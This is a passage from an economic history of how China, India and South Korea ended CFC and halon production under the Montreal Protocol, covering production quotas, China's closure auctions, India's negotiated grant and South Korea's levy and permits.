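| Group | Number of companies | Pressure to change | Record |
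|---|---|---|---|
| CFC and halon makers | 37, on the combined count | Little: demand was growing and the rules exempted existing plants | Output rose until the mid-1990s |
| Household refrigerator makers | fewer than 40 | Export requirements, competition and environmental labels | 27 had labels for low-CFC or CFC-free models by July 1998 |
| Small foam makers without Fund money | more than 1,000 | Little: many had not heard of the Fund or the requirements | The foam industry's use rose from 1991 to 1997 |

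Refrigerator makers wanted to sell to Europe, and many also expected environmental labels to increase their sales at home. CFC producers had the opposite incentive, because they earned money from every extra tonne. A few dozen companies could evidently change quickly when they had a reason to, so the number of producers alone does not adequately explain the missed targets. The government later used production quotas to control output from the same fragmented industry, which supports this conclusion.

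The number of users was a more serious obstacle. Small foam companies served local markets, had limited money and technical skill, and rarely heard about the Fund. Some in Guangzhou had moved from Hong Kong in the early 1990s and were ineligible for the Fund's money because they were foreign-owned. In 1996 the Fund's Executive Committee decided that small companies should apply in groups, but someone still had to find them.

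However, the government could have limited total use without finding every user, by restricting production and imports as EPA had done in the United States. Instead, the early projects paid individual companies to stop making or using the chemicals. If one refrigerator factory gave up CFCs while its supplier kept operating, the supplier could sell the same amount to a foam maker. The World Bank found this approach slow and costly, and concluded that it gave no control over national production or consumption.

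Weak administration therefore best explains the failure to control production before 1997. A World Bank official whom Zhao interviewed in 1997 put NEPA's inexperience first among the obstacles in 1994. He also named the lack of an overall strategy and the large number of companies and ministries involved, which he considered a management nightmare for any one agency. When companies first applied to the Fund in 1992 and 1993, NEPA's project office had no systematic procedure, and neither the office nor the ministries could help them much.

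Fragmentation made these weaknesses more serious. NEPA's small project office might have monitored two or three large CFC plants without local help, but it could not monitor several dozen while also handling applications from users in almost every province.

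## China: closing the plants, 1997 to 2007

Until 1997 the Multilateral Fund paid Chinese companies one at a time to give up ozone-depleting substances, while national output kept rising. The Fund then began paying the Chinese government to keep a whole industry's production under a limit that fell each year. Halon makers came first, and CFC makers followed in 1999. China had been making about 50,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year, but after July 2007 it made roughly 550 tonnes, all for medical inhalers.

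### From single projects to whole industries

Under the World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* for an earlier project, companies received separate subgrants, which did not limit national output. In 1995 the Fund's secretariat introduced an alternative, the sector plan. The Executive Committee would approve a programme for an entire industry, commit the Fund to the full extra cost, and release the money year by year as long as output fell on schedule.

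Chinese officials liked the idea immediately, partly because they worried about the Fund's finances. In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects. Zhao and Ortolano found that officials feared rich countries would stop paying once they lost interest in the treaty. A plan with an agreed total offered steadier funding than a series of separate applications, and it let the government decide how to divide the money within an industry.

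China phased out halons first because they do so much damage to the ozone layer per kilogram. In 1997 it made 34,932 ODP tonnes of halon 1211 and 6,280 of halon 1301, according to the World Bank's project record, *CN ODS IV PHASE OUT PRJ*. China's CFC output that year was 50,351 ODP tonnes. The US Environmental Protection Agency advised on the design of the halon plan.

In 1999, the Executive Committee approved $150 million to close China's CFC plants. edie reported that the work would take ten years and include training for all local environmental bureaus. According to Seidel and colleagues, the Fund based such grants on the revenue owners would lose by closing their plants early. It also considered how much of their capacity the plants had used, whether they were partly or wholly foreign-owned, and whether their equipment could make something else. China could spend the money as it chose,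 provided production fell. It put $17 million into a factory for a CFC substitute.

### The conditions for payment

The World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997) set out the rules for the sector plans. It could not take effect until China had a halon production quota system in force. After that, the money for each industry came in three yearly instalments.

| Share of the year's money | Main evidence that China had to provide |
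|---|---|
| First 50 percent | Output in the previous year was within its target, or output in the first nine months was no more than 80 percent of that target |
| Next 30 percent | Output for the whole previous year was within its target, and signed contracts would bring output down to the new one |
| Last 20 percent | An independent auditor had reviewed the previous year's programme, and the Bank had accepted the report |

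Each industry's first year was exempt from the tests on past performance.

The nine-month test let China draw half of the next year's money before the final figures arrived. A plant working at a steady pace makes 75 percent of its yearly output in nine months, so the test allowed a small margin. The risk was that producers would pass in September and then exceed the target by December, though the Bank could still withhold the other half of the money.

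NEPA, China's environment agency, had its own stake in the tests because it could keep up to 1.5 percent of each year's money as a management fee, paid in the same three instalments. Companies signed contracts that paid them a set amount for each unit of output they gave up. China had to repay any money it spent outside the agreement.

### Quotas that shrank each year

The treaty set a limit on China's CFC output, and the government divided that amount or less among the producers. The limits below apply the treaty's percentages to China's average output in 1995–97.

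| Year | Treaty limit on CFC production, ODP tonnes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | none | 50,351 |
| 1999 | about 47,000 a year, from July | 44,700 |
| 2005 | about 23,500 | – |
| 2007 | about 7,000 | at a rate of about 550 tonnes a year after 1 July |
| 2010 | 0, apart from exemptions | 0 by the project's final review in 2013 |

The treaty required no cuts between the freeze in 1999 and the halving in 2005. Under the stricter sector plan, the government lowered the total quota every year, so the industry did not have to close half its capacity at once.

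A company could sell its quota to another CFC producer or to the government. Suppose two plants each hold a quota of 1,000 tonnes, and one makes a profit of 1 yuan per kilogram while the other makes 3. If the more profitable plant has spare capacity, it can offer 2 yuan per kilogram for the other's quota. The seller makes more than it would by producing, the buyer still makes 1 yuan on each extra kilogram, and national output stays at 2,000 tonnes.

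The quotas also made it worthwhile to pay plants to close. Without them, another factory could have expanded to serve a closed plant's customers, and the Fund's payments would not have reduced total production. *The Multilateral Fund and China's Compliance with the Montreal Protocol* (Zhao 2002) credits the sector approach with closing major loopholes in the project-by-project method.

### Bidding to close

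The environment agency, renamed the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA) in 1998, used a voluntary yearly auction to decide which plants to pay. A halon producer, for example, offered to close all or part of a production line and named a price in yuan per ODP kilogram. SEPA accepted the lowest-priced offers first until the year's money ran out, and paid each winner the price it had asked for.

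Suppose SEPA has 20 million yuan, and three plants each offer to close 1,000 ODP tonnes, or one million ODP kilograms.

| Plant | Offer, yuan per ODP kg | Cost of closing 1,000 ODP tonnes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 million yuan | Wins |
| B | 10 | 10 million yuan | Wins |
| C | 14 | 14 million yuan | Loses |

SEPA closes 2,000 ODP tonnes of production for 18 million yuan. The remaining 2 million yuan is not enough to close all of plant C, but it would have paid to close about 143 tonnes if C had offered to close in part.

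Bids were priced per ODP kilogram, so a kilogram of halon 1211 counted as three and a kilogram of halon 1301 as ten. A halon 1301 maker could therefore ask for more per kilogram of product and still win, which directed the money where it would protect the most ozone.

### Did companies bid their true costs?

Zhao and Ortolano argue that competition gave companies a reason to bid close to their true costs. This is doubtful because each winner received exactly what it bid, so a plant that bid its true cost was no better off for winning.

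If the three offers above are the plants' true costs and the other bids stay the same, plant A can bid 9.90 yuan instead of 8, still win, and gain 1.9 million yuan. Plant B can bid 12, because A's 8 million and B's 12 million together just fit the budget.

If companies cannot see each other's bids, each has to weigh a higher price against a greater risk of losing. For a plant with cost c that bids b, the expected gain per kilogram is:

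(b − c) × P(b)

where P(b) is the chance that the bid wins. Say a plant's cost is 8 yuan, and its owner thinks the chance of winning falls evenly from certainty at 8 yuan to zero at 14. The best bid is 11 yuan, 3 above cost. If stiffer competition means that no bid above 10 can win, the best bid drops to 9. More competition shrinks the margin, but some margin remains.

Competition probably weakened over the years, since several dozen producers could bid at the start and only a handful at the end. But the World Bank notes that companies had to submit a cost breakdown with each offer, which gave officials a way to question inflated prices. Holding out for a better deal was also risky because the following year's quota would be smaller.

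Paying every winner the lowest rejected bid might not have saved SEPA money, although it would have given plants little reason to inflate their offers. In the example, paying two winners at 14 yuan would cost 28 million yuan, which is over the budget, so SEPA could close only plant A, at B's price of 10 yuan.

The size of the CFC grant is another reason to doubt that payments stayed close to cost. The treaty would have let China make about 327,000 ODP tonnes of CFCs between July 1999 and the end of 2009. Spread over that amount, the $150 million grant comes to about 46 cents per kilogram, or 30 percent of the $1.50 that CFCs cost in the 1980s. The payment for each kilogram given up was higher, because many plants kept working for years. By comparison, DuPont had earned about 3 percent on its CFC sales. The comparison is rough, since the grant also had to cover scrapped equipment and dismantling,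 and Chinese producers may have been more profitable than DuPont, but it suggests that many owners did better than break even.

The Executive Committee had fixed the total for the CFC plan in advance, so low bids could not reduce what the Fund paid, and any savings stayed in China. Zhao and Ortolano's claim about timing is better supported. The earlier single projects typically ran late, while the halon and CFC closures finished on schedule.

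### What happened to output

China's halon production in 1999 was about 44 percent below its 1995–97 average. Consumption fell by about the same proportion, so China was not simply replacing its own halons with imports. In 1998, the first year of the plan, it had already met the halon freeze due in 2002. The project set 1 January 2006 as the end date for halon 1211, four years before the treaty's deadline.

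In 1999, the year the freeze began, China's CFC output was about 5 percent below the freeze level and its consumption about 17 percent below. According to UNEP's *Report of the 11th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, China told the other parties that it had met the July 1999 target. The freeze was then only five months old, but the full-year figures support the statement.

The World Bank later reported that China's CFC production peaked at 55,000 metric tons in 1998, which would make the fall in 1999 almost a fifth. That figure is hard to reconcile with UNEP's total of 100,800 ODP tonnes for all Article 5 countries in 1998, because it would leave about 45,800 tonnes for the other producers, who made 52,600 in 1999. China's peak may therefore have been lower, and the 1999 fall smaller.

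Zhao and Ortolano credit quotas and bidding with much of the decline in halon and CFC output. The timing fits, since halon output fell as soon as its plan began and CFC output fell a year later. But local environmental bureaus had also joined the programme in 1997, after years of exclusion, so quotas and bidding began alongside better enforcement, and national totals do not show how much each contributed. However, the halon plan's earlier start explains why halon output fell so much faster than CFC output, which local inspection alone would not.

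### The last plants and the total cost

China closed five of its six remaining CFC plants on 1 July 2007, at a ceremony near Shanghai, according to a World Bank press release from that day. The sixth would stay open to make about 550 metric tons a year for asthma inhalers. But according to a 2014 World Bank summary, all six closed on that date. The press release is more credible because it was written at the time and explains what the sixth plant was for. The Bank's project record also supports it, since the target of zero production by that date excluded CFCs made under the treaty's exemption for essential uses.

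Thirty-one CFC and halon factories had already closed, roughly three a year since the halon plan began. The inhaler industry later relied on its CFC stocks, which the Bank expected to last until regulators approved new formulations in 2013.

The World Bank's figures for the total funding also differ. The 1997 agreement allowed up to $100 million, the project record gives $350 million, and the 2014 summary gives $440 million. The project started with halons and later added nine more sectors, including foam, car air conditioning and carbon tetrachloride, so the total probably grew as the Executive Committee approved new plans. The $440 million figure dates from after the project ended and is the better estimate of what China received under it. That figure covers more than closing the CFC plants, for which the Fund had set aside $150 million.

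### Checking that production had stopped

The sector plans reversed the ministries' old incentive to overstate their figures. Once each instalment depended on staying under a production target, officials had a reason to understate output, and auditors had to look for hidden production.

Local environmental bureaus did the routine checking. In February 1997 NEPA told them to monitor the CFC phase-out, and they began to collect data and inspect companies to verify their reports. SEPA could then compare the bureaus' figures with those from the industrial ministries. Zhejiang's provincial bureau surveyed makers and users across the province. By 1999 SEPA's ozone office had grown to more than 40 people, half of them temporary, at an agency with a total staff of about 200.

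The independent auditor oversaw them, and its report on each year's programme was due by the following July. An auditor can compare records, stocks and contracts at registered plants, but is much less likely to find an unregistered factory.

Dismantling gave more lasting assurance because an idle plant can restart quickly, whereas an owner who has scrapped the reactor and columns has to buy new ones. The Fund counted proper dismantling and disposal among the costs of closing CFC plants. According to the 2014 summary, inspectors verified and certified the dismantling of old equipment at companies that had used the chemicals.

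CFC-11 and CFC-12 are made from carbon tetrachloride, so a company's purchases of it offered a way to check its reported output. At perfect yield, 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride make about 8,900 tonnes of CFC-11 or 7,900 tonnes of CFC-12. A company that buys much more than its reported output requires has either wasted a great deal or made CFCs it did not report.

A separate sector plan cut China's recorded production of carbon tetrachloride from 61,332 ODP tonnes in 2001 to 259 in 2010. The 2001 figure must have included feedstock for CFC plants, because only about 9,200 tonnes were used as a process agent (an aid to making other products). The 2010 figure covers process agents alone. Factories could still legally make carbon tetrachloride as feedstock for other chemicals, and chloroform plants could not avoid producing some. Secret CFC producers could therefore still get their main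 ingredient, as the illegal CFC-11 plants of the 2010s did.

### Fewer producers of a vanishing product

The phase-out reversed the fragmentation that had made the industry hard to control. If plants were equal in size, the Herfindahl index by plant, a measure of concentration, would have risen about sixfold, from 0.027 with 37 plants to 0.167 with six. The increase for CFCs alone would be smaller if the 37 included halon makers.

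The auction encouraged this concentration. A plant that earned little from CFCs had little to lose by closing, so it could bid low and leave early. A more profitable plant would ask for more, lose the early rounds and keep producing, perhaps with quota bought from a weaker rival. But a large plant that could switch to HCFC-22 would also lose little by giving up CFCs, and might have bid lower than a small plant with no other product.

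Each surviving plant had a larger share of the market because the market had shrunk, but did not necessarily produce more. Six plants sharing the treaty's limit for 2007 would have made an average of about 1,200 tonnes each, the same as China's 37 plants averaged in 1999.

Owners could gain whether they sold out or stayed. Selling out brought them money for a business that the treaty would have ended by 2010 anyway. Owners who stayed held a free quota for an increasingly scarce product, and EPA had recognized in 1988 that such a quota was a valuable right. Manufacturers that still depended on CFCs probably bore part of the cost through higher prices.

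SEPA could monitor six plants far more easily than several dozen. The government had reduced the number by limiting total output and paying owners to leave the industry, so it never had to choose which companies should survive. After the July closures, India and South Korea were the leading producers of CFCs and halons in Asia and the Pacific, together making about 15,000 tons a year.

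## India: four producers and a paid phase-out

India had four CFC plants in 1989, by Pfluger's count, and four companies were making CFCs when the country agreed in late 1999 to end production in return for $82 million. China still had six plants after ten years of closures.

### The four companies

Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) names India's four CFC producers as SRF, Gujarat Fluorochemicals, Chemplast and Navin Fluorine. Trellis' *CFC Manufacturers in India Increase Efforts To Save Ozone Layer* refers to Mafatlal Industries, whose CFC business was Navin Fluorine. SRF started making CFCs in 1989.

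From 1995 to 1997 India produced an average of 22,632 ODP tonnes of CFCs a year, according to UNEP, or about 5,700 tonnes per company. China, India and South Korea together had made about 15,100 tonnes in 1986, so Indian output must have grown by at least 7,500 tonnes, and probably by much more, because the 1986 total also included China's larger industry. By 1998 the four Indian companies made 16 percent of the world's CFCs.

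India probably exported at least two-thirds of the CFCs it made in the mid-1990s. It produced nearly 21,800 tonnes in 1995, and had used about 7,000 tonnes of CFCs and halons together in 1994. China made 47,000 tonnes of CFCs a year in 1995–97 and used 57,800. Growing demand at home explains much of the Chinese industry's expansion, but Indian companies depended on foreign customers, many of them in countries that faced the same phase-out dates.

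### What closing a plant was worth

The Multilateral Fund approved $275 million to end CFC production in five Article 5 countries, including $232 million for China and India. Seidel and colleagues report that for India, the Executive Committee estimated the profits that companies would lose on CFCs and the net financial effect of converting their plants to other products, including HCFCs. As in China, the Committee also considered how much of their capacity the plants had used, and it had to decide how many years of losses to cover.

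An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose a plant can make 7,000 tonnes a year but sells 5,000, at a profit of 50 cents per kilogram. Closing it would cost the owner $2.5 million a year. If the plant has eight years of working life left, and the Fund discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, the lost profits are worth $13.3 million today. If the owner could spend $3 million on switching to HCFC-22 and then earn $1 million a year from it, that option would be worth $2.3 million and reduce the loss to $11 million.

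| Assumption | Value of closing the plant |
|---|---|
| Original example | $11.0 million |
| Twelve years of life left instead of eight | $13.2 million |
| Payment for the full 7,000 tonnes of capacity | $16.3 million |
| No switch to HCFC-22 | $13.3 million |
| All three changes together | $23.8 million |

An owner would naturally argue for the last row, and a donor for the first.

### Four years of bargaining

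India and the donors had been arguing about the grant for four years when the Executive Committee met in Beijing, and their positions were far apart. The last column below shows each amount divided by India's average yearly output in 1995–97.

| Position | Amount | Per ODP kilogram of yearly output |
|---|---|---|
| India's original request | $250 million | $11.05 |
| World Bank's estimate | $179 million | $7.91 |
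| India's reduced demand in Beijing | $101 million | $4.46 |
| Final settlement | $82 million | $3.62 |
| Limit of the donors' offer before the settlement | $59 million | $2.61 |

The settlement was less than half of the World Bank's estimate and only $2 million above the midpoint between the last two positions, so bargaining seems to have influenced the final figure more than any calculation of lost profits. India was chairing the Executive Committee when its government announced the result, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, though industrialized countries held half the seats.

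Seidel and colleagues date the approval to 2000, but the Financial Express reported it on 16 December 1999 in *Four firms embark on $82m project to phase out ODS*. According to UNEP, the Fund had approved $345 million for India for all purposes by June 2026. The CFC producers' agreement accounts for nearly a quarter of that total.

### Why India received more per kilogram than China

Analysts quoted by Down To Earth thought India had done well in its phase-out deal, since China produced more than twice as much CFC and received $150 million. The official baselines support this view, but India's advantage was modest.

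| | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for ending CFC production | $82 million | $150 million |
| Average yearly output, 1995–97, ODP tonnes | 22,632 | 47,004 |
| Grant per ODP kilogram of that output | $3.62 | $3.19 |
| Grant per ODP kilogram of 1999 output | $3.64 | $3.36 |

India received 14 percent more per kilogram than China on the baseline figures and 9 percent more on 1999 output. At China's baseline rate, India's grant would have been about $72 million.

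Differences between the plants might explain the extra $10 million. India's were larger on average, so they may have earned more on each kilogram and lost more by closing, but small plants cost more to dismantle per tonne of capacity. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) notes that India's grant also included a technical assistance programme, but China's covered training for environmental officials. The simplest explanation is bargaining. India and the donors were $42 million apart in Beijing, and a slightly different compromise would have removed the gap with China.

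### Ceilings and payments

In July 2000, the Indian government made the agreed ceilings law by issuing *The Ozone Depleting Substances (Regulation And Control) Rules, 2000*. The treaty limits below are the Protocol's percentages applied to India's baseline.

| Year | Ceiling on Indian CFC production, tonnes | Treaty limit, ODP tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 20,706 | 22,632 |
| 2001 | 18,824 | 22,632 |
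| 2002 | 16,941 | 22,632 |
| 2003 | 15,058 | 22,632 |
| 2004 | 13,176 | 22,632 |
| 2005 | 11,294 | 11,316 |
| 2006 | 7,342 | 11,316 |
| 2007 | 3,389 | 3,395 |
| 2008 | 2,259 | 3,395 |
| 2009 | 1,130 | 3,395 |

Over the ten years, the ceilings allowed about 110,000 tonnes, a quarter less than the treaty did. About four-fifths of the difference came before 2005, while the treaty still required only a freeze. The rules set a national total, which the government was to divide among the companies through quotas.

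If output had stayed at its 1995–97 level, the four companies would have made about 116,000 tonnes more than the ceilings allowed. The grant works out at 71 cents per kilogram of that excess, almost half the 1980s price of CFCs. Few commodity producers have profit margins that high, so the grant probably also reflected other costs, or profits the plants could have made after 2009.

India was to receive the money faster than it had to cut production. The schedule provided $12 million at once, $22 million over the next two years and $6 million a year from 2002 to 2009. By the end of 2001 India would have received 41 percent of the grant, while its production ceiling would have fallen by only 17 percent. The Fund could still withhold each later instalment if India exceeded its ceiling.

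### Checking output and exports

The government required the producers to register with the environment ministry, keep records for inspectors and obtain a licence for every export. It also banned new or expanded CFC plants. An amendment to the rules added a system for verifying how much carbon tetrachloride went into other chemicals, and made companies that exceeded their quotas liable to the penalties in the funding agreements. The World Bank's *India* (2001), a record of the closure project, lists independent audits and supervision visits as further checks.

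*India's management and governance in protecting the stratospheric ozone layer* (Garima, 2022) describes how officials reviewed the figures. The ministry's Ozone Cell collected data from producers and trade agencies. A committee chaired by the head of the Central Pollution Control Board examined the data, and a second committee approved them before they went to UNEP. Industry associations sat on the first committee and so helped review their own industry's figures. Garima adds that atmospheric measurements had not verified India's reported totals.

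Exports were harder to follow because India reported exports of ozone-depleting substances for 2004 without telling the Ozone Secretariat where they had gone, and the Secretariat had to ask. The omission mattered because most Indian CFCs probably still went abroad. The companies could lawfully make 13,176 tonnes in 2004, but by then India had banned CFCs in new refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and ordinary spray cans. The main remaining use was in repairing old cooling equipment, and a plan that the Fund approved in April 2004 aimed to eliminate 1,502 ODP tonnes of it.

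In about 2002, the four companies promised to reduce pollution from their plants until the plants closed. UNEP hoped the initiative would also help combat CFC smuggling in South and South-East Asia.

### The end of production

India stopped making CFCs for general use on 1 August 2008, seventeen months before the treaty's final deadline. Mongabay-India's *The journey of phasing out ozone depleting substances* (2025) cites an official account that gives 1 January 2010 as the date for CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride. The two accounts are compatible, since the later date was the treaty deadline for all three. Garima attributes the sharp fall between 2008 and 2009 to an accelerated version of the production agreement.

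The companies gave up little output by stopping early. Producing at a steady pace, they could have made about 2,100 tonnes under the original ceilings between August 2008 and the end of 2009, as much as they had made every five weeks in the mid-1990s.

Medical inhalers were the exception, as in China. The rules of 2000 allowed inhaler makers to use CFCs until January 2010, and the treaty's members then approved a further exemption. Indian producers made a small amount of CFC-12 under that exemption in 2010, including 24.4 tonnes that were not of pharmaceutical grade, which may have come from the same production runs but failed to meet the medical standard. Indian inhaler makers have not used CFCs since 2011, and an expert working for the United Nations Development Programme confirmed this in November 2012.

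### No second payment for HCFC plants

The Executive Committee wanted to avoid paying a company to change from CFCs to HCFCs and then paying it again to give up HCFCs. India's agreement therefore ruled out further money from the Fund for closing any CFC plant converted to HCFCs or for building facilities to make alternatives. The ban would hold even if the treaty's members later changed the rules on HCFCs.

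India's rules of 2000 allowed HCFC use until 2040, but in 2007 the parties to the Montreal Protocol brought the phase-out forward, and India's date moved to 2030. They also told the Executive Committee to revise its policy on second conversions. The committee approved up to $385 million to end HCFC production in China, but in 2015 it was still divided over whether converted plants elsewhere, including in India, could receive more funding.

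India's companies can reasonably complain that the committee took income from HCFCs into account when it valued their CFC plants, and that the new timetable then reduced the years in which they could earn it. How much they lost depends on how long the plants would otherwise have run.

The case for holding India to the agreement is stronger. The clause expressly covered later changes to the treaty, and HCFCs had been under international control since 1992, so the companies knew they were converting to a temporary product. A second payment would also have rewarded them for choosing HCFCs over a more lasting substitute. IFC, the World Bank Group's arm for private companies, reports that SRF developed its own process for HFC-134a, which shows that another route was possible.

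### Four makers and thousands of users

India's entry spread CFC production across more countries, but its own industry stayed concentrated. With four producers, India's Herfindahl index could not fall below 0.25, whereas 37 equal plants in China would give an index of 0.027.

With only four producers in India, an auction like China's would have been a poor way to set prices, because the bidders could easily have guessed one another's costs or agreed on their offers. India instead negotiated a total grant with the Fund, averaging $20.5 million per company. China's grant averaged about $4 million per company if all 37 of its producers made CFCs. The size of the Indian grant gave companies good reason to press their government for more, but each company was large enough for officials to monitor individually.

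The government also used the producers to help regulate sales. Under the 2000 rules, anyone who sold Indian-made CFCs had to register with a manager at the company that had produced them. Officials therefore did not have to find every dealer themselves, but they relied on companies to police their own customers.

CFC users far outnumbered the four producers. Eliminating 702 tonnes of CFCs from foam manufacturing required changes at 122 companies, and the plan to cut 1,502 tonnes from refrigeration repairs included training about 20,000 technicians. The ceiling on the producers' output fell by 1,882 tonnes every year until 2005.

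## South Korea: a domestic producer and the 0.3 kilogram threshold

South Korea seems to have had a single CFC maker, Ulsan Chemical. The country joined the Montreal Protocol in February 1992 without the promise of money that brought in China and India. It used too much CFC per person to qualify for the slower schedule given to Article 5 countries, so its government prepared for the same deadlines as the United States and Japan. By 1995 it had cut its use enough to qualify.

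### Ulsan Chemical

*몬트리올의정서 가입 및 관련법령 시행계획*, the August 1991 plan by the Ministry of Trade and Industry (상공부) for joining the Protocol, named Ulsan as the country's CFC producer and mentioned no other. That November, in a plan for developing substitutes, *CFC 대체기술 개발계획*, the ministry claimed that South Korea was the only developing country to have developed CFCs independently. If so, Ulsan was using a Korean process rather than one licensed from abroad. The ministry had a reason to stress this, since it was arguing that Korean chemists could do the same with substitutes.

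If Ulsan was the only producer, the national output figures are also its own. *Identifying Complementary Measures to Ensure the Maximum Realisation of Benefits* (Lee and Whang, 2004), a working paper for the OECD, puts South Korean CFC production in 1999 at 7,238 tonnes. That matches the 7,200 tonnes left over in UNEP's regional totals and confirms that the unnamed Korean producer was in South Korea.

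Ulsan's output had been much larger a few years earlier. Lee and Whang report that output of CFCs and halons fell by 63 percent between 1992 and 2001, which implies about 21,000 tonnes in 1992. Halon output was only a few hundred tonnes a year in the mid-1990s, so Ulsan probably made close to 20,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1992. By comparison, the average Indian producer made about 5,700 tonnes in 1995–97.

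Ulsan managed this without a secure domestic supply of carbon tetrachloride, its main ingredient. In 1995 South Korea used 14,305 tonnes of it as a raw material, but produced only 3,429 tonnes and imported 10,930.

### The forecasts of 1991

The ministry estimated that demand for the controlled chemicals was growing by more than 20 percent a year. It compared its August forecast with the amounts it expected the treaty to permit, in tonnes:

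| | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast demand | 32,340 | 38,653 | 46,137 | 66,392 |
| Permitted use | – | 20,592 | 20,592 | 11,071 |
| Share of demand permitted | – | 53% | 45% | 17% |

These totals include halons and methyl chloroform, a cleaning solvent, so they overstate the demand for CFCs. The permitted amounts follow the schedule that applied to industrialized countries at the time, which froze use and then halved it in 1995. In November the ministry lowered its demand forecast for 1995 to 60,800 tonnes, but still expected the treaty to permit only 17 percent of that amount.

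The ministry still called membership of the Montreal Protocol unavoidable. South Korea's growth depended on exports, and the ministry expected members to restrict imports of cars, refrigerators, refrigerated containers and insulation from non-members in the second half of 1992. It put trade first among its reasons, which also included the environment and the country's international standing.

The shortage looked more manageable to the ministry after Ulsan and an industry association surveyed users in late 1990. They found 917 companies. Sixty-three foam makers accounted for 40 percent of demand, or about 165 tonnes each, whereas China had more than 1,000 small foam makers. Another 679 companies used refrigerants and shared 19 percent of demand. Foam, cleaning and sprays made up about 80 percent, and the ministry thought existing alternatives could replace much of that.

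### Above the threshold, then below it

The ministry put demand for CFCs alone at about 27,000 tonnes in 1991. Based on the 1994 population of 45.5 million, that is 0.59 kilograms per person, about twice the treaty's ceiling for Article 5 countries. The slightly smaller 1991 population would raise the figure and CFC-113's lower ODP would reduce it, but neither would change it much.

South Korea had to use less than about 13,650 ODP tonnes of CFCs and halons a year to qualify. The CFC figures below for 1992 onwards come from IndexMundi's *Consumption of ozone-depleting CFCs in ODP metric tons*, which republishes UN data. Halon figures for 1993 and 1994 are missing, so the rows for those years use the 1995–97 average of 3,676 ODP tonnes as an estimate. Lee and Whang give this average as the country's treaty limit.

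| Year | Substances counted | Amount, ODP tonnes | Kilograms per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | CFCs (ministry estimate, unweighted) | 27,000 | 0.59 |
| 1992 | CFCs | 19,605 | 0.43 |
| 1993 | CFCs and assumed halons | about 12,400 | 0.27 |
| 1994 | CFCs and assumed halons | about 13,700 | 0.30 |
| 1995–97 average | CFCs and halons | about 12,800 | 0.28 |

South Korea's CFC use fell by 55 percent in 1993, the year after its controls took effect. Stockpiling may explain some of the drop, since companies that bought extra in 1992 would have needed to buy less the next year.

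South Korea did not yet have Article 5 status when it joined, although Lee and Whang describe it as an Article 5 country at that point. UNEP's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993) records that the country's own data put it over the limit. In November 1992 the treaty's members therefore listed it as a contributor to the Multilateral Fund. It owed $919,330 for 1993 and had not paid by September of that year. In November 1993 the members confirmed the classification in UNEP's *Decision V/4*, but agreed to revise it if new data justified a change. Under that classification, South Korea had to give up halons by the start of 1994 and CFCs by the start of 1996.

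By September 1995, South Korea and Singapore had moved into the Article 5 group after reporting use below 0.3 kilograms per person, according to UNEP's *The reporting of data by the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1995). South Korea had not yet submitted its 1994 figures, so the decision must have rested on data from 1993 or earlier. The ministry had been right in 1991 to plan for strict limits, and Lee and Whang's description fits the country only from the mid-1990s.

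### More time, but probably no money

UNEP's *Decision VI/5*, adopted in 1994, allowed a reclassified country to use the rest of the ten-year delay and no longer required it to contribute to the Fund. Members urged such countries not to request grants for their national programmes but did not forbid it.

South Korea probably received no money from the Fund to close its CFC production. Lee and Whang say a domestic levy paid for its phase-out and do not mention a grant. South Korea also probably never owed the 1993 contribution. The decision cancelled unpaid contributions for any year in which a country counted as Article 5, and UNEP's 1995 report grouped South Korea with the Article 5 producers for 1993.

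The existing donors had good reason to want this arrangement. In 1993 the Fund's secretariat estimated that ending production in South Korea would cost $186 million, more than China later received for closing its CFC plants. That is about $8.80 per kilogram of 1992 output, compared with $3.19 per kilogram of baseline output for China. Bargaining might have reduced the amount substantially, as it did for India, but the secretariat expected users in South Korea and eight other countries to need another $450 million.

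### Permits, quotas and a levy

South Korea passed its ozone law in January 1991, thirteen months before it joined the treaty. From 1992 a company needed a licence to make controlled chemicals. Each September, producers and importers had to submit the next year's quantities and sales plans to the ministry for approval. If the industry asked, the ministry could also set rules for how much each customer might buy.

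In May 1992 the government banned imports of CFC-11, CFC-12 and halons, according to Lee and Whang. If Ulsan was the only domestic producer, the ban gave it a monopoly on new supplies of the two main CFCs while the government was shrinking the market. Ulsan could have raised its prices, although a later version of the law, the Republic of Korea's *Act on the Control, etc. of Manufacture of Specific Substances* (2007), let the minister order changes to prices and quantities.

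The levy paid for research on substitutes and recycling. The 1991 rules allowed a charge of up to the full factory price of CFC-11, multiplied by each chemical's ODP. Lee and Whang report that the actual rates were 1.5 to 30 cents per kilogram, at most a fifth of the $1.50 that CFCs cost in the 1980s. At those rates the levy can have done little to discourage use, so the quotas must have done most to limit it. By the end of 2000 the levy had built up a fund of $30 million, which lent money to research institutes.

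Under the 2007 law, unauthorized production carried up to three years in prison, but the maximum fine was 10 million won (roughly $10,000), which the sale of seven tonnes of CFCs at the 1980s price would have covered.

### Ulsan, KIST and the substitutes

The ministry's substitute programme had a budget of 10.7 billion won for 1991 to 1994, about $15 million at the time. Ulsan and another company, Korea General Chemical, were to pay just over a third and then form a joint venture to sell the results.

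Ulsan's laboratory led the work on HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b, for foam and cleaning, and planned a factory by the end of 1992. The Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST), a state research institute, led the work on HFC-134a and two other compounds, with plant designs due by the end of 1995. The ministry hoped to save more than $100 million a year on imports and to prevent a few multinationals from abusing their position in the Korean market.

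In 2001, South Korea still imported its entire supply of HFC-134a, nearly 4,000 tonnes. The research budget for the compound was 3.1 billion won over four years, or about $4 million, whereas DuPont had committed more than $45 million to substitutes in 1989 alone. HCFC production grew from 5,576 tonnes in 1995 to 13,056 in 1999, but fell to 4,543 in 2001 as imports increased. These totals combine Ulsan's new compounds with the older HCFC-22, so they are weak evidence that the programme worked.

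### The end of CFC production

South Korea's own plan started before the Article 5 freeze of July 1999 and cut CFC use by a little over 8 percent a year until 2004.

| Year | CFC production, tonnes | CFC use, ODP tonnes | National plan for use | Treaty limit on use |
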